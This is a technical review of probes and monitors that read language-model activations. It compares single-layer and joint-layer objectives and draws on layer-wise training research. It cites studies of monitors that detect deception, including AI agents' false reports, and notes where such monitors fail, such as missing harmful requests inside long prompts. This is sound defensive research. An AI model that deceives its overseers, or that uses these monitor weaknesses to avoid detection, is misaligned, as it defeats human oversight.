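# Layer-Local and Global Objectives for Probes and Monitors of Model Internals

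## Layers, probes and the two kinds of objective

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts a property of the text the model is processing or writing, such as deception or harmful intent. A monitor is a probe, or any other detector, that flags behaviour while the model runs. Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimated that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. Anthropic and Google both run probes in production.

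Most probes read a single layer, although a language model has dozens. A developer who wants to use more layers can fit a separate probe to each one by minimising a layer-local objective, a training loss that depends only on that layer's activations. Alternatively, the developer can minimise a global objective, a loss that depends on several layers together or on the model's final output. Fitting layer by layer may miss structure that appears only across layers.

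### The residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector that enters it. It computes an update and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + u(l)

Here h(l) is the vector for one token as it enters layer l, and u(l) is the output that the layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from other tokens' vectors into the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

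An activation is the vector h(l) for one token at one layer. A 500-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore produces 16,000 activations, each with thousands of entries. A typical probe uses the 500 activations from one layer, or only the last token's activation at that layer.

The full sum is h(l) = h(0) + u(0) + u(1) + … + u(l−1), so the activation at layer 20 includes the output of every earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. This is a decent argument for reading only one late layer.

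There are two objections to this. First, a total doesn't show which terms were added to make it. A total of 7 could be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2, and the activation at layer 20 alone does not show what layer 12 contributed. Second, many neurons share the stream. Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many neurons in the first half of a 50-layer transformer as the stream has dimensions, and they saw hints that some components erase what earlier layers wrote. Something that is easy to read at layer 10 may be erased or obscured by layer 30.

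### Fitting a probe to one layer

To fit a probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, say y = 1 for deceptive and y = 0 for honest, runs them through the frozen model (its weights do not change), and stores the activation h at the chosen layer. A linear probe turns h into a probability p with a weighted sum:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Logistic regression chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise the average cross-entropy over the N examples:

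loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

This loss is near zero when the probe gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Because w has thousands of entries, researchers usually add a penalty on large weights.

The difference-of-means method needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation of each class and subtracts:

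w = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two deceptive texts give (3, 1) and (1, −1), and two honest texts give (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The class means are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so their difference is w = (2, 0). The deceptive texts score 6 and 2 and the honest ones score 2 and −2, so one deceptive text ties with one honest text. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction (1, −1). Both deceptive texts then score 2 and both honest texts score 0, so any threshold between 0 and 2 separates the two classes.

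The two methods give different directions because both classes also vary along the diagonal (1, 1), for some reason unrelated to deception (topic, perhaps), and this variation affects the first coordinate. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel that effect. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a case like this to argue that the tilt can be a fault. If the model represents deception along the first coordinate, logistic regression has returned the wrong direction, even though it classifies perfectly. Their own probe uses the difference of means. For new data that resemble the fitting data, they multiply this difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), to produce a similar tilt.

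The practice of fitting one probe per layer goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of an image classifier and blocked the probes' training signal from flowing back into the model, so that training the probes could not change it. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probe's error rate over 1,000 image classes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, with almost no increases along the way.

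Alain and Bengio explain this result as a change in the form of the information about the image, not in its amount. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot add information, but deeper layers represent the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Throughout the probing literature, a property is "readable" if a simple probe can recover it, which is a stronger condition than the property being present somewhere in the layer's output. A layer sweep fits the same probe at every layer and compares the results.

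### Scoring a probe

The usual score is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The four texts above form four deceptive–honest pairs. The difference-of-means probe ranks three correctly and ties on one, so its AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875, while logistic regression has an AUROC of 1.

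Real activations show a similar gap. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested probes for hallucination, meaning fluent but false output, on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The difference-of-means direction averaged 0.834, and regularised logistic regression averaged 0.952. Correcting the difference-of-means direction for covariance raised its score to 0.920, so most of the gap in their data comes from correlated variation like that in the toy example. However, Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as other kinds and picked out directions with more causal effect on the model's answers. I would use logistic regression by default for detection, but I would not assume that the model uses the direction it finds.

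AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores. A monitor in use also needs a threshold, which sets its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day produces 10,000 daily false alarms. Operators therefore need low false-positive rates, and a high AUROC guarantees little about how a monitor performs there. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) fitted a one-layer probe to detect false reports by AI agents and tested it on 37 runs that contained such a report and 295 that did not. Its AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs; at 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% all of them. These percentages are rough because there were only 37 positives (18.9% is seven runs), but they show that an operator cannot rely on a 0.01 difference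 in AUROC to choose between two probes.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a probe was fitted on and the data it is used on, can ruin a good probe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to detect cyberattack requests, with no long prompts in the training data. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts. A brief harmful request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

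Distribution shift also matters when comparing objectives, because easy test data hide the differences between them. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) ran a layer sweep for deception on a 32-layer Llama model. On data like the training set, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so no method of combining layers could visibly improve on that. On role-playing scenarios built differently from the training data, the best of their five probes reached 0.706, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

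### Four losses

In the table below, ℓ(p, y) is the cross-entropy for one example, w(l) and b(l) are the weights and offset for layer l, K is the number of layers in use, and "mean" is the average over training examples.

| Objective | What training minimises | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | mean of ℓ(σ(w(l)·h(l) + b(l)), y) | layer-local |
| Score averaging | the one-layer loss, separately at each of K layers; afterwards p = (1/K) Σ σ(w(l)·h(l) + b(l)) | layer-local |
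| Joint probe | mean of ℓ(σ(Σ w(l)·h(l) + b), y) | global |
| Output loss | mean of KL(q̂, q) | global |

Score averaging uses many layers but is still layer-local, because the scores are averaged only after every probe has been trained. Minimising the sum of the K probes' losses would produce the same probes, since no two losses share a weight. Lee and colleagues use score averaging with the five layers that score best in cross-validation.

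The joint probe moves the sum inside the loss. The researcher joins the activations of several layers into one vector and fits a single linear probe to it, as Cunningham and colleagues do. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to w(l) is (p − y)·h(l) whether the probes are separate or joint. With separate probes, p depends on layer l alone, so each probe is trained to solve the whole problem by itself. In a joint probe, p depends on all the layers, so once the other layers bring p close to y, the gradient is close to zero and the example barely changes w(l). Training therefore fits w(l) to whatever the other layers leave unexplained. The problem remains convex, as it is for one layer, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

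Both designs are in use, sometimes in the same paper. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) takes activations from six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. One of its detectors averages separate linear probes, and two others take the six layers jointly as input.

The output loss comes from work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The standard training loss is layer-local because it compares the rewritten activation with the original. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead put the rewritten activation back into the frozen model, ran the remaining layers, and penalised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting next-token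 probabilities q̂ and the original ones q. Both versions also carry a penalty that keeps the number of active dictionary items small. The autoencoder reads only one layer, but its loss depends on every layer after it, so the objective is global. This loss needs no labels, so it can't directly replace the probe losses. It favours the parts of an activation that affect the output, whereas a probe can score well on information that later layers never use.

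A whole network can also be trained with either kind of objective. End-to-end training adjusts all layers using one loss at the output, while greedy layer-wise training gives each layer or block its own loss and passes no gradient back to earlier ones.

### What a joint probe could find

A joint probe cannot find information that single layers lack, because the activations at one layer, taken over all tokens, determine those at the next. Alain and Bengio made the same argument about images. A joint probe can therefore gain only from how the information is represented, since it may be able to read from several layers together what cannot be read from any one of them.

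For example, suppose each activation is a single number. At layer 1, it is a nuisance value of −3 or 3, unrelated to deception. Between layers 1 and 2, the model adds 1 if the text is deceptive and subtracts 1 if it is honest. At layer 2, deceptive texts therefore have activations of −2 or 4, and honest texts have activations of −4 or 2.

- A probe on layer 1 has an AUROC of 0.5.
- A probe on layer 2 has an AUROC of 0.75, since the deceptive text at −2 falls below the honest one at 2.
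- Averaging the two gives 0.75 again. Layer 1 is useless by itself, so its probe learns a weight of zero and contributes a constant.
- A joint probe can put −1 on layer 1 and +1 on layer 2. The nuisance cancels, the update remains, and the AUROC is 1.

Layer 1 is worth having only for what it removes from layer 2, and a layer-local loss gives no credit for that.

The example does not show how common this is in real models. It works because the signal and the nuisance share one dimension. A residual stream has thousands, and if the layer writes its update along a direction the nuisance does not affect, a probe on layer 2 alone will find it. A joint probe also has more weights to fit from the same labelled examples, 24,576 for six layers of 4,096 numbers. Lee and colleagues cite it as an advantage of averaging that no single probe grows as layers are added. A cancellation learned from one dataset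 may also fail under distribution shift, if the nuisance behaves differently there. A global objective is worth using only if the signal is spread across layers so that no single layer makes it readable, and if the pattern holds on new data.

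## What training networks layer by layer shows about local objectives

Researchers have compared layer-local and global objectives most thoroughly in training, where they can train the same network both end to end and layer by layer and see which version works better. End-to-end training has usually worked better, and the gap tends to grow with the number of blocks. The local losses in these experiments often come from what is effectively a linear probe, except that the layer is trained along with it.

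### How greedy layer-wise training works

A researcher first splits the network into K blocks, F(1) to F(K), and attaches a small classifier, called a head, to every block except the last, which keeps the network's normal output. Activations flow forward as usual:

h(k) = F(k)( sg[h(k−1)] )

Here h(k) is the output of block k, and sg is the stop-gradient operator, which passes values forward unchanged but stops gradients in the backward pass. The head g(k) predicts the label y from h(k). The loss ℓ(g(k)(h(k)), y) updates only block k and its head. After training, the researcher discards the heads and keeps only the last block's prediction. With K = 1, there is no boundary between blocks at which to stop gradients, so the procedure is ordinary end-to-end training.

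Some researchers train all the blocks at once, while others train one block and freeze it before starting the next. Either way, block 1 is trained without any signal about how block 2 uses its output, which is why the method is called greedy. The benefit is mostly practical, because an isolated block can update and release its memory at once, whereas end-to-end training must keep each layer's activations in memory until the gradient has come back through all the later layers.

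Layer-by-layer training goes back to the 1960s. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2006, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2007, trained deep networks one layer at a time without labels, then used the result as a starting point for ordinary end-to-end training. Better training techniques soon made that first stage unnecessary. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2018) revived the method as a full replacement for end-to-end training. With linear heads, its layer-by-layer network beat AlexNet, the network that made deep learning standard in image recognition. With heads one or two layers deeper, layer-by-layer training brought VGG-11, an 11-layer network, to the same accuracy as end-to-end training.

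Other researchers dropped the labels or the backward pass. Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, trained isolated modules without labels and concluded that perceptual tasks do not necessarily need end-to-end training on a supervised loss. Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) runs the network forward twice, once on real data and once on false data, and trains each layer to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data.

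### Separable features, missing information

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) found that test error rose as they split a network into more locally trained blocks. They trained ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. End-to-end training gave a test error of 7.37%. Greedy training with linear heads gave 10.30% with 2 blocks, 16.07% with 4, 21.19% with 8 and 24.59% with 16. The architecture and data were the same each time, so dividing the loss among 16 blocks more than tripled the error.

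They then froze the finished networks and trained linear classifiers on each layer. The first block or two of the greedy networks produced far more separable features than the same layers of the end-to-end network, but the later blocks added very little. The end-to-end network's features became steadily more separable with depth, as Alain and Bengio had found for ResNet-50, and overtook those of the greedy networks near the end. Comparing the networks with a probe on an early layer would therefore have favored the worse one.

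To explain this, Wang and colleagues estimated how much the activations h at each layer reveal about the input image x and the label y, measured as the mutual information I(h, x) and I(h, y). They estimated I(h, x) by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from h, and I(h, y) by training a new convolutional network to classify the image from h. In the end-to-end network, I(h, y) stayed level across layers while I(h, x) fell gradually, so the network was discarding detail that the task did not need. In the greedy networks, both quantities fell within the first few blocks, and later blocks cannot restore label information that earlier ones have discarded.

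These estimates measure what a second network can recover, not true mutual information, which is hard to estimate in networks of this kind and can be infinite. But the pattern appeared again in a more controlled test. Wang and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto photographs at one of 64 positions, so each image could be labeled by its digit, background or position. They trained networks on one label at a time. End-to-end training kept the information about the label in use, while greedy training with four blocks usually lost some of it.

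Their explanation is that an early block with a small head cannot use all the label-relevant information in the image, so it keeps what helps its own head and discards the rest, including information that a deeper network could have used.

### The InfoPro loss

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to reward each block for keeping information about the input, even when its own head has no use for it. They call this the information propagation, or InfoPro, loss:

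L = α [ −I(h, x) + β I(r\*, h) ]

The first term rewards information about the input. The second penalises information about r\*, the "nuisance": whatever in h is unrelated to the label, such as the weather in a photograph of a car. The weights α and β are not negative. Nobody can measure r\* directly, but because it is independent of the label, the following holds:

I(r\*, h) ≤ I(h, x) − I(h, y)

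Substituting this into the loss gives an upper bound that a researcher can minimise instead:

L ≤ −λ₁ I(h, x) − λ₂ I(h, y), with λ₁ = α(1 − β) and λ₂ = αβ

Each block gets two small helper networks. One reconstructs the image from h, and its reconstruction error replaces the first term. The other classifies the image and is trained with either cross-entropy or a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart. Setting λ₁ to zero gives greedy training. The table shows test errors for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, where end-to-end training has an error of 7.37%.

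| Local training | 2 blocks | 4 blocks | 8 blocks | 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, linear heads | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| Greedy, larger heads | 8.69% | 11.48% | 14.17% | 16.21% |
| InfoPro, cross-entropy | 8.13% | 8.64% | 11.40% | 14.23% |
| InfoPro, contrastive | 7.76% | 8.58% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

InfoPro roughly halves the error at 16 blocks, but most of that gain comes from its larger heads. The networks in the second row had heads of the same design as InfoPro's and no reward for keeping information. At 16 blocks, the larger heads alone account for 8.4 of the 11.8 points that separate the first row from the last. The reconstruction term lowers the error by about 2 more points and the contrastive loss by about 1.5. Even without these terms, a block with a better head is less short-sighted, because its loss gives credit for features that need further processing.

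The best weights also differed by depth. The first of four blocks did better with little weight on the label, and the third did better with more. With only two blocks, local training can be as accurate as end-to-end training. On ImageNet, a ResNet-101 trained this way with InfoPro had an error of 21.85%, against 22.03% end to end, and used about 40% less memory.

### Layers with different roles

Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, measured how much of the accuracy lost to layer-local training they could recover by retraining only the later layers. A ResNet-50 with each residual block trained on its own loss reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% when trained end to end. They kept the early layers of the locally trained network, up to the point where linear separability stopped improving, and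 retrained the rest end to end. Accuracy rose only to 90.8%, so most of the gap came from the early layers, as the information-loss account predicts.

Greater depth also improved accuracy less under local training. Moving from VGG-11 to ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 91.5% to 94.7% with end-to-end training, but only from 89.3% to 89.9% with layer-wise training using one-layer heads.

A toy example from the same paper shows how a layer can learn to discard useful information. Points of class A lie about 3 units from the origin, mostly to the right, and points of class B lie about 1 unit from it, mostly to the left. Distance from the origin separates the classes perfectly, but a linear head cannot compute distance, so the best it can do is compare left with right. Sakamoto and Sato show that training a linear layer under this head, with the usual penalty on large weights, shrinks the vertical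 direction towards zero. A class A point at (−0.5, 2.96) and a class B point at (−0.5, 0.87) then map to the same point, and no later layer can separate them. If the loss is instead applied after several nonlinear layers, the network can keep both coordinates and compute the distance later.

Sakamoto and Sato also tracked how strongly each layer's activations depended on the input and on the label. They used normalised HSIC, a statistic that detects nonlinear dependence and is easier to estimate than mutual information. As ResNet-18 trained end to end, dependence on both fell in the middle layers, while the layers near the output stayed strongly dependent on the label. This difference between layers is the "layer-role differentiation" in the paper's title. Under layer-wise training, dependence declined in the same way in all of these layers. Layers trained on the same loss end up with the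 same role, so adding more of them helps little.

They then tried a remedy similar to InfoPro, adding a term to each local loss that rewards dependence on the input. As intended, dependence on both the input and the label rose in every layer, but accuracy got worse. Weaker versions of the term did not help either. A layer can keep all the information in its input by copying it, without computing anything useful. The two papers measured information differently and used different heads, so their results do not strictly conflict. Together with the second row of the table above, the results suggest that information loss is a symptom of an underlying problem that rewarding information cannot fully fix.

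### Backward feature correction

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, make a theoretical case that early layers need later ones in order to learn the right features at all. Their networks square their inputs at each layer, so that depth corresponds to the degree of a polynomial. They give this target function as an example:

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1 (x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The efficient way to learn the target function is in two stages. The early layers compute s = x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a later layer computes s + 0.1(s + x₃²)². But if the early layers train alone, they approximate the whole target with a polynomial of degree 4. Multiplied out, the last term of the target contains 0.1x₃⁴ and several products of x₃ with the other variables, so the best fit includes x₃. It might be (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴. This fits the target better than s does, but it is the wrong feature to build on,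 and if the early layers then freeze, every later layer has to build on it.

When all the layers train together, the later layer gradually learns the 0.1(…)² term. That removes the term from the error the early layers are trying to reduce, and x₃ drops out of their features. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. (The weights of a joint probe adjust to one another in the same way.)

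Their theorem puts a size on the effect. Let α(ℓ) be the weight of layer ℓ's contribution to the target, which shrinks with depth. Suppose that training the first ℓ layers has brought the prediction error down to ε. Then the squared error in the features of any earlier layer j is, up to constant factors and a rotation of the features, at most

(α(ℓ+1)² + ε²) / α(j)²

If successive layers contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01, training only the first of these leaves a squared error of about 0.01 in its features. Training the second with it reduces that error to about 0.0001, so the first layer's features improve because the layer above it is learning.

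The proof covers only squaring networks with particular input distributions and a depth that grows extremely slowly with the number of inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li do not prove that layer-wise training must fail on these functions; they say only that they know of no simple layer-wise method that succeeds. Their experiments on ordinary networks also suggest that training layers together works better. They trained the first layer of AlexNet alone for 80 epochs (passes through the data), until its features stopped improving. When they let the other layers train too, the first layer's features improved again. In moderately wide VGG and ResNet networks, accuracy under strict layer-wise training stopped improving after about three layers.

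This also explains why deeper heads helped Belilovsky and colleagues. A head with hidden layers does some of the correcting that the network's later layers would have done, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li do not count training with deep heads as layer-wise.

### When greedy training catches up

In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (October 2026) reported a case where the accuracy penalty for local training disappears. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without labels, using the Barlow Twins loss. This loss takes two altered copies of each image and trains the network so that each feature agrees across the copies while different features stay uncorrelated. They then classified each test image by a vote among the 200 training images with the most similar features. The table shows the final accuracy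 of the four-layer network as they multiplied the number of channels in every layer.

| Width | End-to-end | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 67.69% | 63.60% |
| 8× | 77.32% | 75.37% |
| 16× | 77.83% | 77.03% |
| 32× | 75.39% | 78.29% |

This fits the information-loss account fairly well. A wide layer has room to pass on features that have no immediate use, which a narrow layer may have to drop. Mansur and Zylberberg tuned the training settings only for the end-to-end networks, so the comparison did not favour greedy training.

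Greedy training's lead at 32× width is less impressive than the fact that it caught up with end-to-end training at all. Part of the lead comes from a decline late in end-to-end training, where accuracy in one run peaked at 77.43% and ended at 75.39%. A decaying learning rate raised the final accuracy to 77.08%, still about a point below greedy training. In an eight-layer network, the two methods nearly tied at 16×, the largest width tested. With SimCLR, another self-supervised loss, end-to-end training kept a small lead at every width.

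The widest end-to-end network also reached a lower Barlow Twins loss than the greedy one, even though it classified worse. That loss was the training objective, and it did not quite match the classification test. Training on a global objective coordinates the layers to improve that objective, which helps only as far as the objective matches the intended task.

Lyu, Wu and Du (2025) raise a different challenge in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, arguing that end-to-end training is, in effect, already layer-wise. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs and, throughout training, used estimated mutual information to compare each layer with the layers of the finished network. The shallow layers came to resemble their final form quickly, and the deep layers took much longer.

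That is good evidence about the order in which layers settle, but it does not make the two methods equivalent. As an early layer in an end-to-end network settles, it receives gradients that have passed through every later layer. Wang and colleagues found that its features are therefore less separable than a locally trained layer's and keep more information about the label. Lyu and colleagues also propose a local loss, which they report performs about as well as end-to-end training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It penalises the entropy of each layer's activations, which pushes the layer to keep less information, while InfoPro's first term pushes it to keep more, so the amount of information kept is evidently not the only thing that matters.

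### Results on transformers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers with ten to a thousand classes. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and until 2026 researchers had tried local training mainly on small models. In October 2026, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues trained transformers with 125 million and 400 million parameters, split into one, two or four blocks (*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*). Each block's head predicted the next token.

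With the simplest heads, the cross-entropy loss at 400 million parameters was higher than with end-to-end training by 0.041 nats (natural-log units) for two blocks and 0.112 nats for four. The larger gap means a perplexity about 12% higher (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better). At both model sizes, and for every type of head, the gap more than doubled from two blocks to four. With four blocks, the gap was somewhat smaller in the larger model, but that model was both wider and deeper, so it is unclear whether width was responsible.

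The pattern inside the models resembles the one Wang and colleagues saw in images. In a four-block model, the local losses of all four blocks followed nearly the same curve, and the first block predicted the next token almost as well as the full stack did. Moon and colleagues call this "representation myopia", but they note that matching losses do not directly show that information has been lost.

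Changing the heads also helped here, with heads that contained a transformer layer closing between 22% and 41% of the gap. Moon and colleagues also trained some heads to predict the token after next as well as the next one, which pushes a block to keep information that is useful further ahead. With four blocks and 400 million parameters, doing this only for the first block cut the gap from 0.075 to 0.062 nats, while doing it for every block with a head raised the gap to 0.086. They ran each configuration only once, but both changes are several times larger than the run-to-run noise of about 0.0025 nats. Training a block to predict further ahead seems to help only when enough layers remain to use the information it keeps, much as InfoPro's first block did best with little weight on the label.

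Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, scaled local training to 2 billion parameters. In the usual method, each head has its own readout, the large matrix that turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. SOLO instead gives every head a read-only copy of the final block's readout from the previous training step. No gradient passes between blocks, but the copy carries information from the top of the network to the bottom.

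With four blocks, perplexity on WikiText, a standard test set drawn from Wikipedia, was 11.2% higher than with end-to-end training at 340 million parameters and 6.1% higher at 2 billion. With two blocks, it was 3.1% higher at 2 billion parameters. Average accuracy on six other language tasks stayed within one percentage point of end-to-end training in every case.

The shared readout contributed to this, though it also meant that training was no longer purely local. At 1.3 billion parameters with two blocks, perplexity was 22.29 with the shared readout, 22.73 with private readouts, and 21.61 with end-to-end training. In a smaller model, Yin and colleagues measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, between the local gradients and those that end-to-end training would have produced. It was 0.52 with private readouts and 0.70 with the shared one.

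SOLO also made the middle of the network much easier to read. When Yin and colleagues applied the final readout to intermediate layers of an ordinary end-to-end model, the top prediction matched the model's final prediction 16% to 51% of the time. The SOLO model's intermediate outputs matched its final prediction 71% to 75% of the time. The end-to-end model was still the better language model. Its middle layers encode information in a form that suits later layers, and the final readout cannot decode much of it.

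### The lesson

In a network that is still being trained, rather than frozen, the features that score best on a local objective can be worse for the whole network. Let S(h) be the best accuracy that a small head can reach from the activations h, and let V(h) be the best accuracy that all the remaining layers can reach from h. Greedy training chooses features with a high S, but the finished network's accuracy depends on V, and one set of features can have a higher S and a lower V than another.

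Suppose the input is three bits. Bits a and b are independent coin flips, the label is 1 when they differ, and bit c matches the label 80% of the time. The first block can pass on only two bits. If it passes on a and b, a linear head can classify at most 75% of cases correctly, because no straight line separates "same" from "different". If it passes on c and either of the others, the head gets 80%. A block trained greedily, to maximize its own head's accuracy, therefore keeps c, and no later layer can do better than 80%. A network trained end to end keeps a and b, scores lower at the first layer, and gets every case right at the second. The conflict disappears if the block is wide enough to pass on all three bits, or if the head has a hidden layer and so can compare a with b.

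## Whether that lesson applies to reading a frozen model

In the three-bit example, the first block's training loss determines which two bits the later layers receive. A probe on a frozen model only measures S(h). Fitting it doesn't change the weights, so each layer's output stays the same, and so does V(h), the accuracy that the remaining layers can reach.

A bad fit therefore does much less harm. If a researcher fits a poor probe to layer 20, the activations are unchanged and they can fit a better one. The main argument against local objectives in training, that they destroy information, therefore does not apply to probes. However, a one-layer probe can still miss information that a joint probe would read.

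### One full layer determines all later ones

Let H(l) be the activations of all tokens at layer l. In an ordinary transformer, the update that layer l adds to each token is a fixed function of H(l). So H(l) determines H(l+1), which determines H(l+2), and so on up to the output. Processing data cannot add information about a label Y, which gives

I(Y; H(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; H(l)) and I(Y; H(l), H(l+1), …) = I(Y; H(l))

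The second equation implies that layers 11 to 32 add no Shannon information about deception beyond what is in all of layer 10.

In theory, later layers do not lose information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pointed out that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in current language models, after random initialisation and ordinary training, two different prompts almost surely give different final activations at the last token alone. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the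 activations of one full layer, by trying vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduces the activation. The proof does not cover quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to fewer bits.

Most probes read only part of a layer, so a second layer can add information. Before the first layer, the last token's activation holds only that token's embedding. If every prompt ends with the same end-of-turn marker, this activation contains essentially no information about the request. Attention in later layers brings in information from the other tokens. A probe that reads only the last token can therefore benefit from a later layer, although reading more tokens at the same layer would also provide the missing information.

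The argument fails for some new architectures. With attention residuals, a design from the Kimi team, each layer's input is a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, and the weights depend on those outputs (*Depth Memory* (2026) gives the equations). According to *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), the motive is that an ordinary residual stream still contains early features, but later layers cannot pick them out individually. In a model with attention residuals, the input to layer 10 no longer determines what layer 11 computes, because layer 11 can read layer 3's output directly. Several layers together may then hold information that a single layer lacks.

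### Usable information

By Shannon's measure, every full layer of an ordinary transformer is equally good, so the measure doesn't help in choosing one. It ignores the work needed to extract the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a page of hexadecimal code. They note that the code has the higher information content, but only the picture would warn a person in time.

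Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a definition. They first fix a family V of permitted predictors, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

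I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only logistic regressions, usable information measures how much a linear probe could learn with unlimited data, and the probe's cross-entropy on test data estimates H_V(Y | X). Y is then "readable", in the probing literature's sense, when usable information is high for a simple V.

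Computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which determines its plain text and so has the same Shannon information about any label as that text. A language classifier can predict almost nothing from the encrypted message, so decrypting it raises the usable information from about zero. Similarly, in the three-bit example, bits a and b determine the label, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it. But the best logistic regression on them outputs 50% every time, so the usable information is 0 bits. It rises to 1 bit once a layer has computed whether a and b differ.

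So the two formulas above don't hold for usable information. A later layer can have more of it than an earlier one, and two layers together can have more than either one alone.

Xu and colleagues also bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound tightens with more examples and loosens as V gets richer. A joint probe's extra weights make V richer, so the probe needs more labelled data for an equally reliable estimate.

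### What a second layer adds

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to several inputs. To measure what a representation R adds to a baseline B, they fit one probe to B and R joined together and another to B with zeros in place of R, then subtract:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

R's score measures only what R adds to B, so it doesn't drop when R lacks information that B already has. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, B was the model's input layer, which represents each word without its context. Ordinary probing of RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model, suggested that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. After conditioning on the input layer, they found that only the information already available from the word itself decays, while the information that depends on context persists into much deeper layers.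 The decline in a layer sweep can therefore exaggerate how much information the late layers have lost.

B can also be the best single layer and R the others, so that conditional probing directly tests whether a joint probe can gain anything from the other layers. Two recent comparisons come close to this test. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes predict whether a model needs an external tool for a task. Across six models, a probe on all layers together had an AUROC between 0.024 and 0.033 higher than the better of the middle and last layers. Only those two layers were tested individually, so another layer might close some of the gap. *How Much is Left?* (2026) includes a full layer sweep for probes that predict how many tokens a model has left to write. On Qwen3-4B, the all-layers probe had a lower error than any single-layer probe.

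These gains show that several layers can be easier to read than one, but they do not explain why. The joint probe may be cancelling noise that the layers share, averaging out noise that they do not share, or fitting the data better because it has more weights. Score averaging can also average out unshared noise, so only cancelling shared noise clearly needs a joint fit.

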